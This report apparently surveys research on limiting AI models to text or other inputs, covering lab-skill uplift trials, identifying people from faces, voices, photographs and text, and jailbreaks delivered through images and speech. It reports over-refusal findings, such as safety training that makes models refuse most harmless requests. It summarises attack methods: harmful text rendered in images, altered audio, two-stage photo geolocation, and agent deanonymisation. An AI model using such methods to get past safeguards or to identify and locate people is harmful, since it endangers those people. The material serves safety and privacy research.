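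Suppose half the participants are struggling with cell culture and the other half are doing fine. Each struggling participant would have a 40% chance of success without sending pictures and a 60% chance with them. Those doing fine also have a 60% chance, and they send no pictures because they see no need to. If all the struggling participants send pictures, both halves succeed 60% of the time. The number of pictures sent then has no association with success, even though sending them raised the struggling participants' chances by 20 percentage points.

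The bias could also run the other way. Diligent participants might send more pictures but succeed for other reasons, such as reading more protocols, which would make images look more useful than they were. The direction of the error is unknown, and the interval is wide enough to include a moderate positive or negative association.

The image count is incomplete because Hong and colleagues could not export files from Anthropic's Claude, which accounted for about a quarter of all the tokens. They counted only images sent to OpenAI's and Google's models, so some people recorded as sending no images may have sent many to Claude. The count also doesn't separate images that could show the model something a novice would struggle to describe, such as a photograph of cells under a microscope, from those that only save typing, such as a photograph of a bottle's label.

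The transcripts are more useful here than the count. The models gave good step-by-step instructions for cell culture but struggled with DNA assembly, often producing wrong sequences and recommending the wrong materials. Better image understanding would not have fixed these errors, which were in the text, and removing image input would not have made them much worse. Laboratory equipment also turns many observations into text or numbers. In this trial, a machine counted the cells and reported what share were alive, and a company read the participants' DNA and returned the sequence. A novice can type or paste all of these results into a text-only model.

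Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model. Hong and colleagues suggest that demonstrations teach skills such as sterile technique better than written exchanges do. If they are right, novices in this laboratory benefited from watching videos, which they could still do if the model had no image input.

The internet group's results give some support for this. More than half of the group succeeded at cell culture without AI, although the researchers had expected the task to be hard because it depends on judging the health of cells by eye. People with a search engine can evidently learn to do some of that judging themselves.

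### A camera that watches the bench

The uploads are weak evidence about live video, which could let a model catch mistakes that a novice never thought to photograph or ask about. This possibility is the strongest reason to expect visual input to increase uplift.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes early attempts at Los Alamos in which volunteers used a version of ChatGPT that handled video, audio and text. Most found it distracting and went back to written instructions. Its output also repeatedly included instructions to press a red button on machines that didn't have one.

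For the pilot study, the researchers switched to OpenAI's o1, a model that reasons step by step before answering. Participants communicated with it by typing. Ten laboratory employees with no bench experience tried to make *E. coli* produce a precursor of insulin. On the first attempt, three of the five with AI finished, compared with one of the five with only the internet. After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had finished. Romero-Severson and colleagues report a total of three for the internet-only group, but they describe only one further success, which would make the total two.

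Each group had only five people, so one or two lucky participants could account for the difference, and staff helped anyone who got stuck. Still, novices in the pilot completed real laboratory work with an assistant that could not see what they were doing. The pilot cannot establish that text works better than video, because the model changed along with the inputs. A more capable model with a camera might have done better, and the red-button errors may have come as much from the video model's tendency to make things up as from trouble interpreting what the camera showed.

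Newer systems do more. Scientific American's *AI-powered smart goggles are helping novice scientists perform like experts* describes LabOS, which puts a small camera and a display into laboratory goggles. The display shows the next step when the wearer finishes one, and flashes a warning if they reach for the wrong tube, before the mistake happens. *Human-AI Co-Embodied Intelligence for Scientific Experimentation and Manufacturing* (2025) introduces APEX, a comparable system that runs on mixed-reality goggles, which overlay computer graphics on the wearer's view.

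If goggles like these do bring novices up to the level of experts, the camera may be only part of the reason. LabOS also lists the protocol steps and runs a timer in the wearer's view, so the wearer doesn't have to put down a pipette and walk to a laptop. A system without a camera could do both, and the wearer could say "done" to move to the next step. Warning the wearer about the wrong tube would be harder without a camera. The model could ask the wearer to read out the label, but a wearer who is sure the tube is right might not bother to look.

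Most research on wearable devices that give live guidance is aimed at legitimate training. *From Seeing to Acting* (2026), a survey of smart glasses, recommends testing whether learners can carry on after the help stops, and finds that existing datasets do not yet connect help from wearable devices to lasting skill. That gap is serious for a school, but it matters much less for somebody who wants to complete one dangerous procedure, because they can keep wearing the device. Live guidance could therefore provide a great deal of uplift even if a study found that it teaches people almost nothing.

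### The missing experiment

A trial could settle the question by giving participants the same harmless tasks and randomly assigning them to three groups. The first group would send text and images to a model that accepts both. The second would use the same model, but the company's servers would reject any images. The third would have the internet and no AI. Participants in all three groups could see their own work, watch YouTube and use the same equipment, and the judges would not know who was in which group.

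Let p_V be the success rate with images, p_T the rate with text only and p_0 the rate without AI. The AI's uplift with images is p_V − p_0, and the share of it that the restriction removes is

(p_V − p_T) / (p_V − p_0)

If the rates were 40% with the multimodal model, 35% with the text-only model (p_T) and 20% with no AI, the restriction would remove 5 of the 20 percentage points of uplift, or a quarter. If p_T were 22%, it would remove nine-tenths. The group without AI matters because the same five-point difference would be five-sixths of the uplift if the AI added only six points in total.

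The analysis would have to compare the groups as assigned, including people who were allowed to send pictures but never did. Comparing only those who sent them would bring back the problem of the struggling novices. Including everyone would make the measured effect smaller. If 60% of the group allowed to send pictures did so, and this raised their success rate by ten percentage points, the difference between the whole groups would be six points.

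Detecting small differences requires large trials, which may be why a trial comparing text-only models with models that accept images is missing. Hong and colleagues observed a gap in cell culture of 68.8% against 55.3%. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 200 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size. If images accounted for only half the gap, it would need nearly 800 in each group. The trial with 153 people took eight weeks and required a fully equipped laboratory.

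Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend dividing a procedure into segments that a participant can attempt even after failing the previous one. An experimenter could then switch image access on and off at random between segments, so that each person served partly as their own comparison. This could require far fewer participants, although what someone learned from a picture in one segment might carry over into the next and make images look less useful than they are. Recording which stages people reach, not just whether they finish, would also provide more information about each participant.

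A test of live guidance needs a slightly different design. All participants wear the same goggles and see the same instructions, but for a randomly chosen half, the camera sends nothing to the model, and they say "done" to get the next step. Since both groups would have the display, any difference in success would come from the model's access to the camera feed.

Experiments without human participants would be much cheaper. Running one model on the 172 virology questions with and without their pictures would mostly take computing time, as would testing a hacking agent in a terminal with and without screenshots. The results would show whether the restriction lowers the model's performance enough to justify the expensive trial with human participants, though not what a novice could do in a lab.

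## Do limits on faces, voices and photographs stop AI from identifying people?

Withholding images and sound from an AI system stops it from recognising faces and voices, unless another sensor supplies them, but the system can often still identify someone from a page of text about them. In the laboratory, a novice could type in what they saw. Here, the system's perception of a person is itself the harm, because a passer-by may not want a machine to work out their name, mood or home address. Developers have mostly let their models receive faces and voices and trained them to refuse certain questions, which protects people less reliably than withholding the input.

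### OpenAI's staged release of images and voice

In 2022, OpenAI finished training the version of GPT-4 that accepts images, but it did not offer image input broadly until September 2023. Its *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, describes the trials in between. Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for blind and low-vision people, began with nearly 200 testers in March 2023. By September it had 16,000, who requested about 25,000 descriptions of photographs a day.

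OpenAI initially withheld some faces from its model. In *Image to Text AI and Blurred Faces* (2023), Be My Eyes told its users that OpenAI's system might blur people in their photographs or leave faces out of the descriptions. Blurring hides only part of an image, so the model still receives the room, the clothes and any name badge.

According to the system card, OpenAI trained the public release to refuse to name a person in a photograph or judge whether two photographs showed the same person. OpenAI also trained it not to state sensitive traits such as age or race, or draw conclusions that a picture cannot support, such as someone's job. OpenAI tested identification on celebrities, members of Congress and its own employees, and reported that the model refused more than 98% of the time.

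A similar policy followed for voices in 2024. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card*, as quoted by ConductAtlas, a site that records technology companies' policies, describes training the model not to identify people by voice. If a stranger recites "four score and seven years ago", the model should still name Abraham Lincoln as the source, but it should refuse to name a celebrity who says a random sentence. The model may therefore use what a transcript would reveal, but not the sound of the voice, to identify someone. Correct behaviour rose from 83% to 98%, according to ConductAtlas' summary. Willison (2024) noted that the model also refused to guess traits such as a speaker's intelligence, but gave hedged answers about plausibly audible ones, such as nationality.

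### Withholding an input or refusing a use of it

A developer who wants to stop a voice assistant from recognising speakers can give the model only a transcript of each recording. If the model receives the recording itself, the protection depends on the model refusing every time.

He, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *The Deployment of End-to-End Audio Language Models*, tested how reliably GPT-4o refuses to identify speakers by voice. They collected recordings of 12 public figures, all published after the model's training data ended, and discarded every clip whose transcript alone let GPT-4o name the speaker. With simple changes to its instructions, the model refused between 1.5% and 16.1% of requests, depending on the speaker. When it answered, it was right every time for Donald Trump, 64.4% of the time for Barack Obama and 11.5% of the time for the poet Ocean Vuong.

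OpenAI's 98% figure therefore does not apply to users who try to get around the refusal. The experiment is weaker evidence about private individuals, because their voices are much less likely to have appeared in the training data with their names.

Refusing to answer questions about a voice also doesn't help when the voice affects the answer to a different question. In a test by He and colleagues, GPT-4o heard 43 synthetic voices, all saying that they considered themselves great construction workers, and was asked whether to promote each speaker. It recommended promotion for 13 of the 20 male voices (65%) and 8 of the 23 female voices (34.8%). The sample was small, and some other versions of the test showed less bias or none. But a model that read only transcripts could not have favoured either group, because all 43 transcripts would have been identical.

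He and colleagues draw on the principle of least privilege, a computer security rule that each part of a system should get only the access it needs. An assistant that sets timers needs only a transcript of the user's speech, but a language tutor that corrects pronunciation needs the audio, so its developer would have to rely on refusals or some other safeguard.

Limiting one company's chatbot also leaves other face-recognition tools available. For *Vision Language Model Fusion for Explainable Face Recognition* (2026), researchers downloaded four open vision-language models, ran them on their own graphics card and used them to score the similarity of two faces from 0 to 1. This is close to the comparison that OpenAI trained GPT-4 to refuse. Specialised face-search services are also more capable than GPT-4, which could recognise only people with many photographs online. The Decoder, in *OpenAI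 doesn't want GPT-4 to be used for facial recognition*, judged GPT-4's abilities nowhere near those of Clearview AI and PimEyes.

### Where was this photograph taken?

A photograph without any faces can still reveal where somebody lives. In 2023, OpenAI reported that GPT-4 could generally name only the city. Shi, Xiao and colleagues found in *Not Where You Think* (2026) that newer models can often do better. They tested models on 525 outdoor photographs from around the world, without famous landmarks or stored location data. Google's Gemini 3 Flash placed 25.71% of the photographs within one kilometre of their true location and 58.48% within 25 kilometres. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini placed 16.95% and 48.38% within those distances. Each attempt cost less than 20 cents.

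Gemini's median error was about 9 kilometres, but its mean error was 521 kilometres because a small number of guesses were very far off. Someone who relied on a single answer could search in the wrong country, but a stalker who already knew the victim's city could rule out such an answer.

The method has two stages. The model first lists clues, such as plants, road markings and shop signs, without guessing the place. It then reasons from the list, searching the web and narrowing the location from country to street. When Shi and colleagues simply asked GPT-5-mini where the photographs were taken, it located 7.62% of them to within a kilometre, and 11.05% when it could also search the web. The two-stage method raised the share to 16.95%.

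Blurring faces would leave nearly all of the clues that Gemini used to locate photographs. Among the photographs it located to within a kilometre, signs were a clue in 69.2% and small pieces of infrastructure in 65.7%. Gemini writes down its clues before reasoning about them, so a detailed caption could give many of the same clues to a text-only model. In one example, Gemini identified a shopping district in Austin, Texas, from the names of two shops, red kerbs and the style of the buildings.

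The person posting a photograph can restrict the input too. Shi and colleagues built a tool that edits a few small details so that the scene suggests a different, plausible place. It cut Gemini's success rate at locating photographs to within one kilometre from 25.71% to 3.81%. Removing revealing details without adding false ones was much less effective, lowering GPT-5-mini's success rate only from 16.95% to 10.86%. The edits do not rely on a developer making its model refuse to locate photographs, but they falsify the picture and do not protect photographs already online.

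### Finding a name from text alone

Text can identify people because it takes surprisingly little information to single someone out. Picking one person from the roughly 340 million in the United States takes

log₂(340,000,000) ≈ 28 bits

There are about 42,000 US postal codes, 29,000 possible birth dates for people under 80, and two sexes. Together they can supply up to

log₂(42,000 × 29,000 × 2) ≈ 31 bits

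The real figure is lower because people are spread unevenly, but the privacy researcher Latanya Sweeney found that these three facts were enough to single out 87% of the US population. Someone still has to connect the facts to a name, which used to take an investigator hours of searching.

Wen and Li (2026), in *AgentDoxx*, measured how well AI agents can do that searching. They started with 822 people who had described themselves on Reddit and linked to a public web page. A language model used facts from each page to write an interview with that person about using AI at work, and reviewers removed names and other direct identifiers. Each agent received the text and was asked to identify the interviewee. The five best configurations named the right person in 47.0% to 48.3% of cases. Even without web search, three models with public weights identified 15% to 28% of the interviewees from what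 they had learned in training.

An attacker would not have to check every guess, because for the six strongest configurations with search, 89% to 97% of the names that the model marked as high-confidence were correct. Masking the names of people, places and organisations also gave limited protection. In a sample of interviews that the agents had identified before masking, 85.3% were still identified by at least one agent afterwards.

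These rates would be much lower for a random member of the public, because everyone in the test had a web page and the interviews drew on facts from it. Wen and Li examined 1,250 real anonymised interviews that Anthropic had released and verified matches for 43, or 3.4%. The true number could be higher, since nobody outside Anthropic has the names to check against.

AI agents can also identify people from data that contains no prose. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (2026) describes an agent that worked from records of people's movements, which were simulated but based on consenting participants. Among people who could be unambiguously identified from the records, the agent identified 72%, taking about 17 minutes and $2.24 per attempt. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026) tested agents on the anonymous film ratings that Netflix once released for a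 competition. When given the fewest ratings, agents recovered 79.2% of identities, compared with 56.0% for an older matching method. Places, times and ratings would all fit into typed fields, so even a form can collect enough to identify someone.

In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI agent could identify real people from their writing. They took 338 users of the technology forum Hacker News who had linked their accounts to LinkedIn, summarised each user's posts and removed direct identifiers. The agent correctly named 226 of them (67%), named the wrong person in 25 cases and mostly abstained in the rest. Each attempt cost $1 to $4. The researchers caution that people who link their accounts are probably easier to find than people who try to stay anonymous. They also say that a skilled investigator could use the same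 clues, so the main change is the cost.

### Traits and emotions in voices and faces

Withholding sound more clearly limits what a system can infer from how someone speaks. *HearSay Benchmark* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 audio models on eight speaker traits, using more than 22,000 clips. The open models averaged 92.89% on gender but only 25.87% on income and 14.52% on education. When models received transcripts instead, even the best results were well below random guessing.

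Models may have scored below chance because they replied that they could not tell, which would count as wrong, rather than because the words misled them. The clips also came largely from public lectures, which may contain little about the speaker's life. Earlier work that Wen and Li cite found that language models could infer location, occupation and income from people's online writing. A transcript still contains any personal details the speaker mentions, such as their salary, even though it omits their accent.

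Inferred traits can also help single someone out. In *Voice Privacy from an Attribute-based Perspective* (2026), 31.9% of speakers had a combination of inferred traits that nobody else in the dataset shared, compared with 38.9% when the researchers used the true traits. Errors in inference made fewer speakers unique but put more speakers in groups of fewer than five, so they did not reliably protect speakers from being singled out.

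Emotion is harder to measure, because people disagree about what a face expresses. In one benchmark, four psychology experts rated 2,500 generated portraits on 40 emotions, and they agreed little with one another about most of the emotions. The benchmark's creators concluded that vision-language models did not reliably do better than guessing. *Parsed Text Understates Vision-Language Models* (2026) disputes this, reporting that a model's agreement with the experts can be lower or higher than their agreement with one another, depending on how researchers extract its ratings. A model that writes poor answers about faces may therefore still have useful information about them internally. However, agreement with experts about a generated face is not evidence that a model can tell what a real person feels.

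### What leading models refuse now

Tests suggest that leading developers now treat faces more strictly than places or text. *MultiPriv* (2025) found high refusal rates for OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-5 on tasks that involved re-identifying people, and intermediate rates for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Most of the open models refused only occasionally. But in the 2026 experiments, models from OpenAI and Google worked out where photographs were taken and named interviewees when researchers asked them to. A company's terms of use may still forbid what its models do in such tests.

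AI models' refusals to infer traits from a voice vary by trait as well as by company. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-4o's audio version refused every request to infer a speaker's weight and 63.44% of requests to infer gender. Gemini 2.5 Flash refused 61.12% of requests about income but only 1.55% about gender. Adding an instruction to protect privacy raised the average refusal rate of six other models from 27.76% to 99.93% for income, but only from 0.86% to 0.87% for gender.

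An agent may find a person's name even when it refuses to reveal it. Wen and Li found that privacy instructions cut correct identifications from 75.1% to 21.6% in one set of tests. But in 37% of the responses that withheld the name, the agent had already retrieved it during its search, so anyone with access to the search records could see it. Without the interview, the agent would have had nothing to search for.

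### The European Union's rules

The EU's AI Act, unusually, makes some legal duties depend on the kind of data a system uses. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data, which is data about the body or behaviour, such as a facial image, a voice or a way of walking. Article 5 bans using AI to infer emotions in workplaces and education, except for medical or safety reasons.

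That ban does not mention biometric data, but the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published in February 2025, interpret it as limited to such data, for consistency with the definition. Under the guidelines, the ban covers inferring emotion from facial expressions, posture or typing rhythm, but not from the content of written text. An employer could therefore use AI to look for anger in the wording of staff emails without breaching this ban, but not in the timing of their keystrokes. By the same logic, a transcript of a phone call would probably count as text. Data protection law still applies in all these cases, and the guidelines are non-binding, as the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur notes on its page *Prohibited practices*.

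This makes modality restriction a possible way to comply, since a system that receives only written words cannot infer emotion from a face. But it protects workers only from certain methods, because under this article an employer may still lawfully learn from their messages that they are unhappy.

The ban on building face databases is similarly limited to AI that collects facial images indiscriminately from the internet or security cameras to create or expand a database for recognising people. The Commission says the ban does not cover voice samples. It says the ban also excludes searches for matches to one uploaded face, because it classes those searches as targeted.

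Input modality also appears in the Act's rules for general-purpose models. The Act classifies a model as having "systemic risk", which gives its developer extra duties, if its capabilities are among the most advanced. It presumes this when training used more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations, and the Commission can also designate models below that level. In the 2024 text, Annex XIII lists the criteria for designation, including the number of parameters, the number of users, and the model's input and output modalities. A text-only model can still qualify, so a developer cannot avoid these duties just by removing image input.

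The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act in July 2026, left the definition of emotion recognition and the workplace ban unchanged. It added two bans on AI outputs, which took effect on 2 December 2026. They cover AI that generates intimate images of people without their consent and AI that generates child sexual abuse material. According to a guide to the omnibus, the amendments also delayed by 16 months the duties for the high-risk uses listed in Annex III. Those uses include emotion recognition that the Act permits, such as a shop reading its customers' faces.

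### The cost to blind and low-vision people

OpenAI's early limits on describing faces hurt blind and low-vision people most. Be My Eyes called the missing descriptions "frustrating and disappointing" for its users. Testers wanted to know what the people they met looked like, and what they themselves looked like in photographs. One told the company what it had meant to get descriptions of relatives, including some who had died. Sighted people get this information by looking, so withholding it to protect other people's privacy burdens a group that already has less access to it.

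Be My Eyes replied that describing a face is different from identifying its owner. OpenAI accepted the distinction and said it was designing safeguards to let the product describe people without naming them. A blind user could then learn that a woman with grey hair was smiling at them. Refusing only to name people preserves much of the benefit, but the user still wouldn't know whether the woman was their neighbour. In 2023, OpenAI left open whether visually impaired people should receive special consideration, and said it hoped to find a way for them to identify people someday.

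Developers can also limit whom a system recognises. Microsoft's Seeing AI, an app for blind people, recognises faces that its user has taught it, according to Tilacum's *What GPT-4o Vision Actually Changed for Blind Users*. The app can tell a user that a friend has come in without being able to name every stranger on the street. Friends might still object to being included, but the user can ask them.

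Describing people without naming them and recognizing people from a small personal collection both require the camera to stay on. The first approach also relies on the model refusing to name people, and He and colleagues showed that such refusals could easily fail for voices. The second is more reliable if the system contains no other names to match, but this is hard to arrange with a general model that learned celebrities' faces in training. For strangers, whose faces the model has never seen with a name attached, the greater risk is connecting the model to a face-search service. A developer can withhold that connection and still provide descriptions to blind users.

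## Are models easier to misuse through images and sound than through text?

Models are often easier to misuse through images than through text, especially when the harmful request is written in the image itself. But some models are easier to misuse through text. An image can also change how a model responds to a harmful request typed beside it, including by making the model refuse more. There is much less evidence about sound.

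### Four comparisons with different answers

*Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compared text-only prompts with prompts that included an image in eight commercial models. Twenty-six professional red teamers, who attack systems to find their weaknesses, wrote 363 harmful prompts with an image and a text-only version of each. People then rated how harmful the answers were, without knowing which model had written them or whether the prompt had included an image. The attack success rate was 35% for text-only prompts and 31% for prompts with an image.

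The models differed far more than these averages suggest. OpenAI's GPT-4o gave harmful answers to 30% of the text prompts but only 9% of those with images, while Alibaba's Qwen VL Plus gave them to 31% of the text prompts and 47% of those with images. The gaps nearly closed in the next generation. GPT-5 had rates of 26% for text and 27% for images, and Qwen Omni had rates of 33% and 35%. From GPT-4o to GPT-5, the rate for images tripled while the rate for text fell slightly, so anyone who had judged GPT-4o's image input fairly safe would have had to test again a year later.

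*Lingua-SafetyBench* (Shi, Shao and colleagues, 2026) also suggests that models are easier to misuse through text than through images. The study assembled 100,440 harmful image-text pairs in ten languages and tested 11 open models on them. The average attack success rate was 47.18% when the harm lay mainly in the text and 32.25% when it lay mainly in the image.

Two other studies found that models were easier to misuse through images than through text. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (Lee, Yoon and Kim, 2026) compared harmful instructions, covering 13 kinds of harm, presented as typed text and as pictures of the same text. In three open models, the pictures raised the attack success rate by an average of 11.6 percentage points. *Safe in Its Own Words* (Yousaf, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) made a similar comparison with about 100 harmful requests and three open models that write out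 their reasoning before they answer. The success rate was higher with images by 13.9 percentage points in R1-OneVision, 19.0 in MiMo-VL-7B-RL and 51.5 in LLaVA-CoT.

### What each study held constant

These results conflict less than they seem to, because the studies compared different things. Ford and colleagues matched the request and the style of attack within each pair, but they let the red teamers use images in several ways. In 211 of the 363 image prompts (58%), a harmless picture accompanied harmful text, so any safeguard that worked on text could still act on the harmful words. Only 89 prompts moved the text into the image, and the other 63 paired a harmful picture with harmless text. The overall rate of 31% pools all three kinds.

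Lee and colleagues instead moved the whole instruction into the image without changing its meaning, which isolates the effect of the medium much better. They also compared the fully rendered instruction with three versions that already included an image, such as one that displayed only a key phrase. Across all four comparisons, the rate rose by an average of 6.99 points, and it rose in 126 of 156 combinations of model, comparison and type of harm. The effect is therefore fairly consistent in these three models, though well short of universal.

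Every prompt in Shi and colleagues' benchmark includes an image, so the 15-point gap between its two halves doesn't measure the difference between text and images. The halves also contain different requests from different sources, and models may simply be more willing to answer the requests in one half.

A model may also fail to understand a request made through an image, which complicates the results for images. Shi and colleagues split these prompts evenly among three kinds of image. Attacks succeeded more often when the image contained writing, with average success rates of 21.21% for pictures without writing, 35.49% for writing alone and 40.05% for the two together. In one of the study's examples, a model understood an image with English writing and gave a harmful answer, but misread the Arabic version and gave a harmless, irrelevant one. The second answer also counts in the statistics,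 where it makes the model look safe.

The averages by language fit this explanation. When the harm was mainly in the image, models gave harmful answers more often in English and Chinese (34.39%) than in the other eight languages (31.72%). When the harm was mainly in the text, they gave harmful answers less often in English and Chinese (44.14%) than in the others (47.94%). The models probably had better safety training in English and Chinese, but were also more reliable at reading images in those languages. If so, image input will lose some of its apparent safety as models get better at reading images.

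Yousaf and colleagues kept the request the same but added a typed warning, which told the model that the prompt was harmful and that it should refuse. Their three gaps therefore partly measure how well the warning worked. For LLaVA-CoT they also reported results without it:

| LLaVA-CoT's attack success rate | Typed request | Request in an image | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without the warning | 55.6% | 70.1% | 14.5 points |
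| With the warning | 0.0% | 51.5% | 51.5 points |

Without the warning, the gap is close to the 11.6 points that Lee and colleagues found. The other 37 points arose because the warning stopped every harmful answer to typed requests but only about a quarter of the harmful answers to images. The comparison is also imperfect, because LLaVA-CoT received no image in the typed condition and so did not use its usual multimodal reasoning mode.

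On this evidence, putting a written request into an image makes it somewhat more likely to succeed in the open models tested. The advantage can disappear or reverse when the harmful words stay in the typed prompt, or when the model has to work out the request from a scene.

### Images built for attacks

An image might help an attacker because of what it contains or merely because it is there. In *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?*, Chen, Dawoud and colleagues (2026) separated these possibilities by giving GPT-4o the same 313 harmful requests with and without images. The requests succeeded in 1.3% of attempts when sent alone, 0% with an unrelated, harmless image attached, and 28.4% with an image built according to a published attack. The pattern held in all but one of the other models they tested.

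A model's resistance to one type of attack image did not reliably predict its resistance to another. One attack succeeded 81% of the time against GPT-4o and 2% of the time against Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, while another succeeded at similar rates against both (28% and 32%). A developer who tested only the first attack would conclude that Claude's image input was safe.

Chen and colleagues then tried to identify which property of the images was responsible. They attributed a difference in attack success to a property only if the two sets of images differed in no other property they measured. Five differences were statistically solid, but only one met this rule. In Qwen3-VL-8B, the attack succeeded about 12 percentage points less often when the images were unrelated to the request. No other model clearly showed this effect. The 12-point difference is uncertain because an AI judge scored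 the answers, and its results differed from another judge's by up to 18 points. That disagreement is too small to explain the jump from 1.3% to 28.4%.

A developer who wanted to keep image input but filter out dangerous pictures would have to guess what to look for, because so little is known about what makes these images work. Chen and colleagues tested two simple measures of how much detail an image contains, and neither reliably distinguished the parts of attack images from ordinary photographs. In one model, two renderings of the same attack with different borders and padding had success rates 19 points apart, although the researchers had not set out to study borders.

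### Spoken requests

Sound has had less attention, and the available results lack the comparison that matters most here. In *Beyond Text*, Kumar, Jena and colleagues (2025) turned written harmful requests into synthetic speech and played them to three models: Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the audio version of GPT-4o. In most categories, plain speech almost never succeeded. The exception was questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, where it succeeded 19% of the time against Gemini 2.5 Pro and 25% against GPT-4o.

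Simple alterations to the sound pushed the rate in that category as high as 75% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 74% for GPT-4o. The rate for general harmful requests mostly stayed below 10% even when they were altered. Kumar and colleagues infer that the models' safeguards respond more to familiar patterns of sound than to meaning. That would explain why a change that leaves speech understandable could get past them, but not why the same alterations had so little effect on general harmful requests.

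Kumar and colleagues, who work for the AI security company Enkrypt AI, also tested image models on the original typed requests, but they report no such baseline for the audio models. Without one, the 25% could mean that speech gets past a safeguard that would have stopped the typed question, or that GPT-4o's audio version answers a quarter of these questions whether they are typed or spoken. The rise from plain to altered speech is better evidence, because both conditions used the same models and requests. It suggests that attackers can exploit features of audio that a transcript would not contain.

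### Safety training learned from text

The most common explanation for these gaps is that developers mainly use written examples to teach models to refuse. A model may then learn to recognise a dangerous request in words but miss the same request in an image. Azulay, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbreaking Vision-Language Models Through the Visual Modality*, found evidence of this in Claude Haiku 4.5, where the image version of one attack succeeded for 40.9% of requests and a closely matched text version for 10.7%. They counted a request as a success if any of five attempts worked, so the rate for a single attempt would be lower.

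The effect of the warning in Yousaf and colleagues' experiment supports the same conclusion. LLaVA-CoT could refuse when told to, since it refused every typed request after the warning. It could also read the text in the images, since it gave harmful answers to it. Yet it often failed to apply the warning to that text. Yousaf and colleagues tried five other warnings, including one that told the model to treat writing in an image exactly as if the user had typed it. Even with the best of these, attacks succeeded 22.9% of the time against R1-OneVision and 25.2% of the time against LLaVA-CoT.

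Adding training examples with images makes attacks less successful, as expected if the cause is a lack of such examples, but it can also make models refuse harmless requests. Training on VLGuard, a set of safety examples that include images, cut LLaVA-CoT's average attack success rate from 58.1% to 0.5%, but raised its refusal rate for harmless requests that only looked or sounded risky from 30.7% to 97.4%. Yousaf and colleagues' own method, in which the model writes training examples with guidance, had a slightly higher attack success rate of 1.7% but refused far fewer of the harmless requests, at 55.9%, which is still more than the original model refused.

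Text-based safety training cannot fully explain why models are easier to misuse through some types of input than others. If it did, GPT-4o should have been easier to misuse through images, but in Ford and colleagues' test it was much easier to misuse through text. OpenAI may have trained GPT-4o to be especially cautious about images, but outside testing can't establish that.

Models also treat typed text and images of text differently when the text is harmless. Lee and colleagues gave 13 models a passage that contradicted what the model would otherwise answer, either as typed text or as an image of the text. They scored each model from −100, if it followed only the typed version, to 100, if it followed only the image. On one set of questions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 43 and GPT-5.4 scored 15, so the image influenced both more than the typed text did. The LLaVA models had negative scores.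 When Lee and colleagues prepared images for Qwen2.5-VL the way LLaVA does, its score on another set of questions fell from 10 to −37 with no change to its weights. Because the gap between typed text and images depends on how software cuts up the image, it is unlikely to come only from what a model learned about refusing.

### What a blank image does

In *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026) attached a plain white image to typed requests that never mentioned an image, and compared the answers with those to the same requests without it. A blank image contains nothing for a model to recognise as dangerous or safe, so if attaching one changes how often a model refuses, the reason cannot be that the model misunderstood the picture.

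Zhang and colleagues tested 17 open vision-language models on 1,319 harmless requests that sound risky, such as one about creating a convincing online persona for a harmless prank, and 655 harmful ones. Five of the models have an optional reasoning mode, which the researchers tested both on and off, making 22 model settings in all. Another AI model judged whether each answer was a refusal.

With both sets, the researchers could check whether a model had become better or worse at recognising harm, or was just refusing more or fewer requests overall. Signal detection theory, a method for analysing yes-or-no decisions, separates the two. It treats the model as if it scored every request for apparent harmfulness and refused any that scored above a threshold.

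Let H be the share of harmful requests that a model refuses and F the share of harmless ones. The function z turns a share into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, so that z(50%) is 0, z(84%) is about 1 and z(16%) is about −1. The refusal threshold is

c = −½(z(H) + z(F))

and the separation between the two sets is

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

A lower c means that the model refuses more across both sets. A higher d′ means that its refusals distinguish the sets better.

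Pixtral-12B, an open model from the French company Mistral, is a useful example because both measures changed. With text only, it refused 48.2% of the harmful requests and 3.6% of the harmless ones. With the blank image, it refused 23.8% and 4.2%. That gives

text only: c = −½(−0.05 − 1.80) ≈ 0.92

blank image: c = −½(−0.71 − 1.73) ≈ 1.22

The threshold rose by about 0.3, so the model refused less overall. Zhang and colleagues report this shift as −0.29, calculated from the unrounded figures, because they reverse the sign so that a positive shift means more refusal.

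Pixtral also became worse at telling harmful requests from harmless ones, with d′ falling from about 1.76 to about 1.01. If only the threshold had moved, refusals would have fallen to about 37% of harmful requests and just under 2% of harmless ones. With the blank white rectangle, refusals of harmful requests instead fell much further, by roughly half, while refusals of harmless ones barely changed, so the model became no more helpful with harmless requests.

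The threshold shifted clearly in 17 of the 22 settings, meaning that the 95% interval excluded zero. Ten became stricter and seven looser. The following settings show how widely the effect varied:

| Setting | Harmless requests refused: text, then blank image | Harmful requests refused: text, then blank image | Threshold shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | 40.0%, 74.1% | 90.1%, 96.8% | +0.73 |
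| Gemma-3-12B | 4.5%, 15.6% | 76.9%, 92.5% | +0.69 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Instruct | 50.3%, 77.6% | 96.9%, 98.5% | +0.52 |
| Pixtral-12B | 3.6%, 4.2% | 48.2%, 23.8% | −0.29 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | 50.8%, 27.8% | 97.5%, 93.4% | −0.54 |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B, Clean version | 20.9%, 4.8% | 61.8%, 29.3% | −0.85 |
| MiMo-VL-7B-RL, reasoning on | 22.9%, 3.0% | 90.7%, 71.0% | −0.95 |

In all 14 settings where refusals changed clearly for both harmful and harmless requests, they either rose for both or fell for both.

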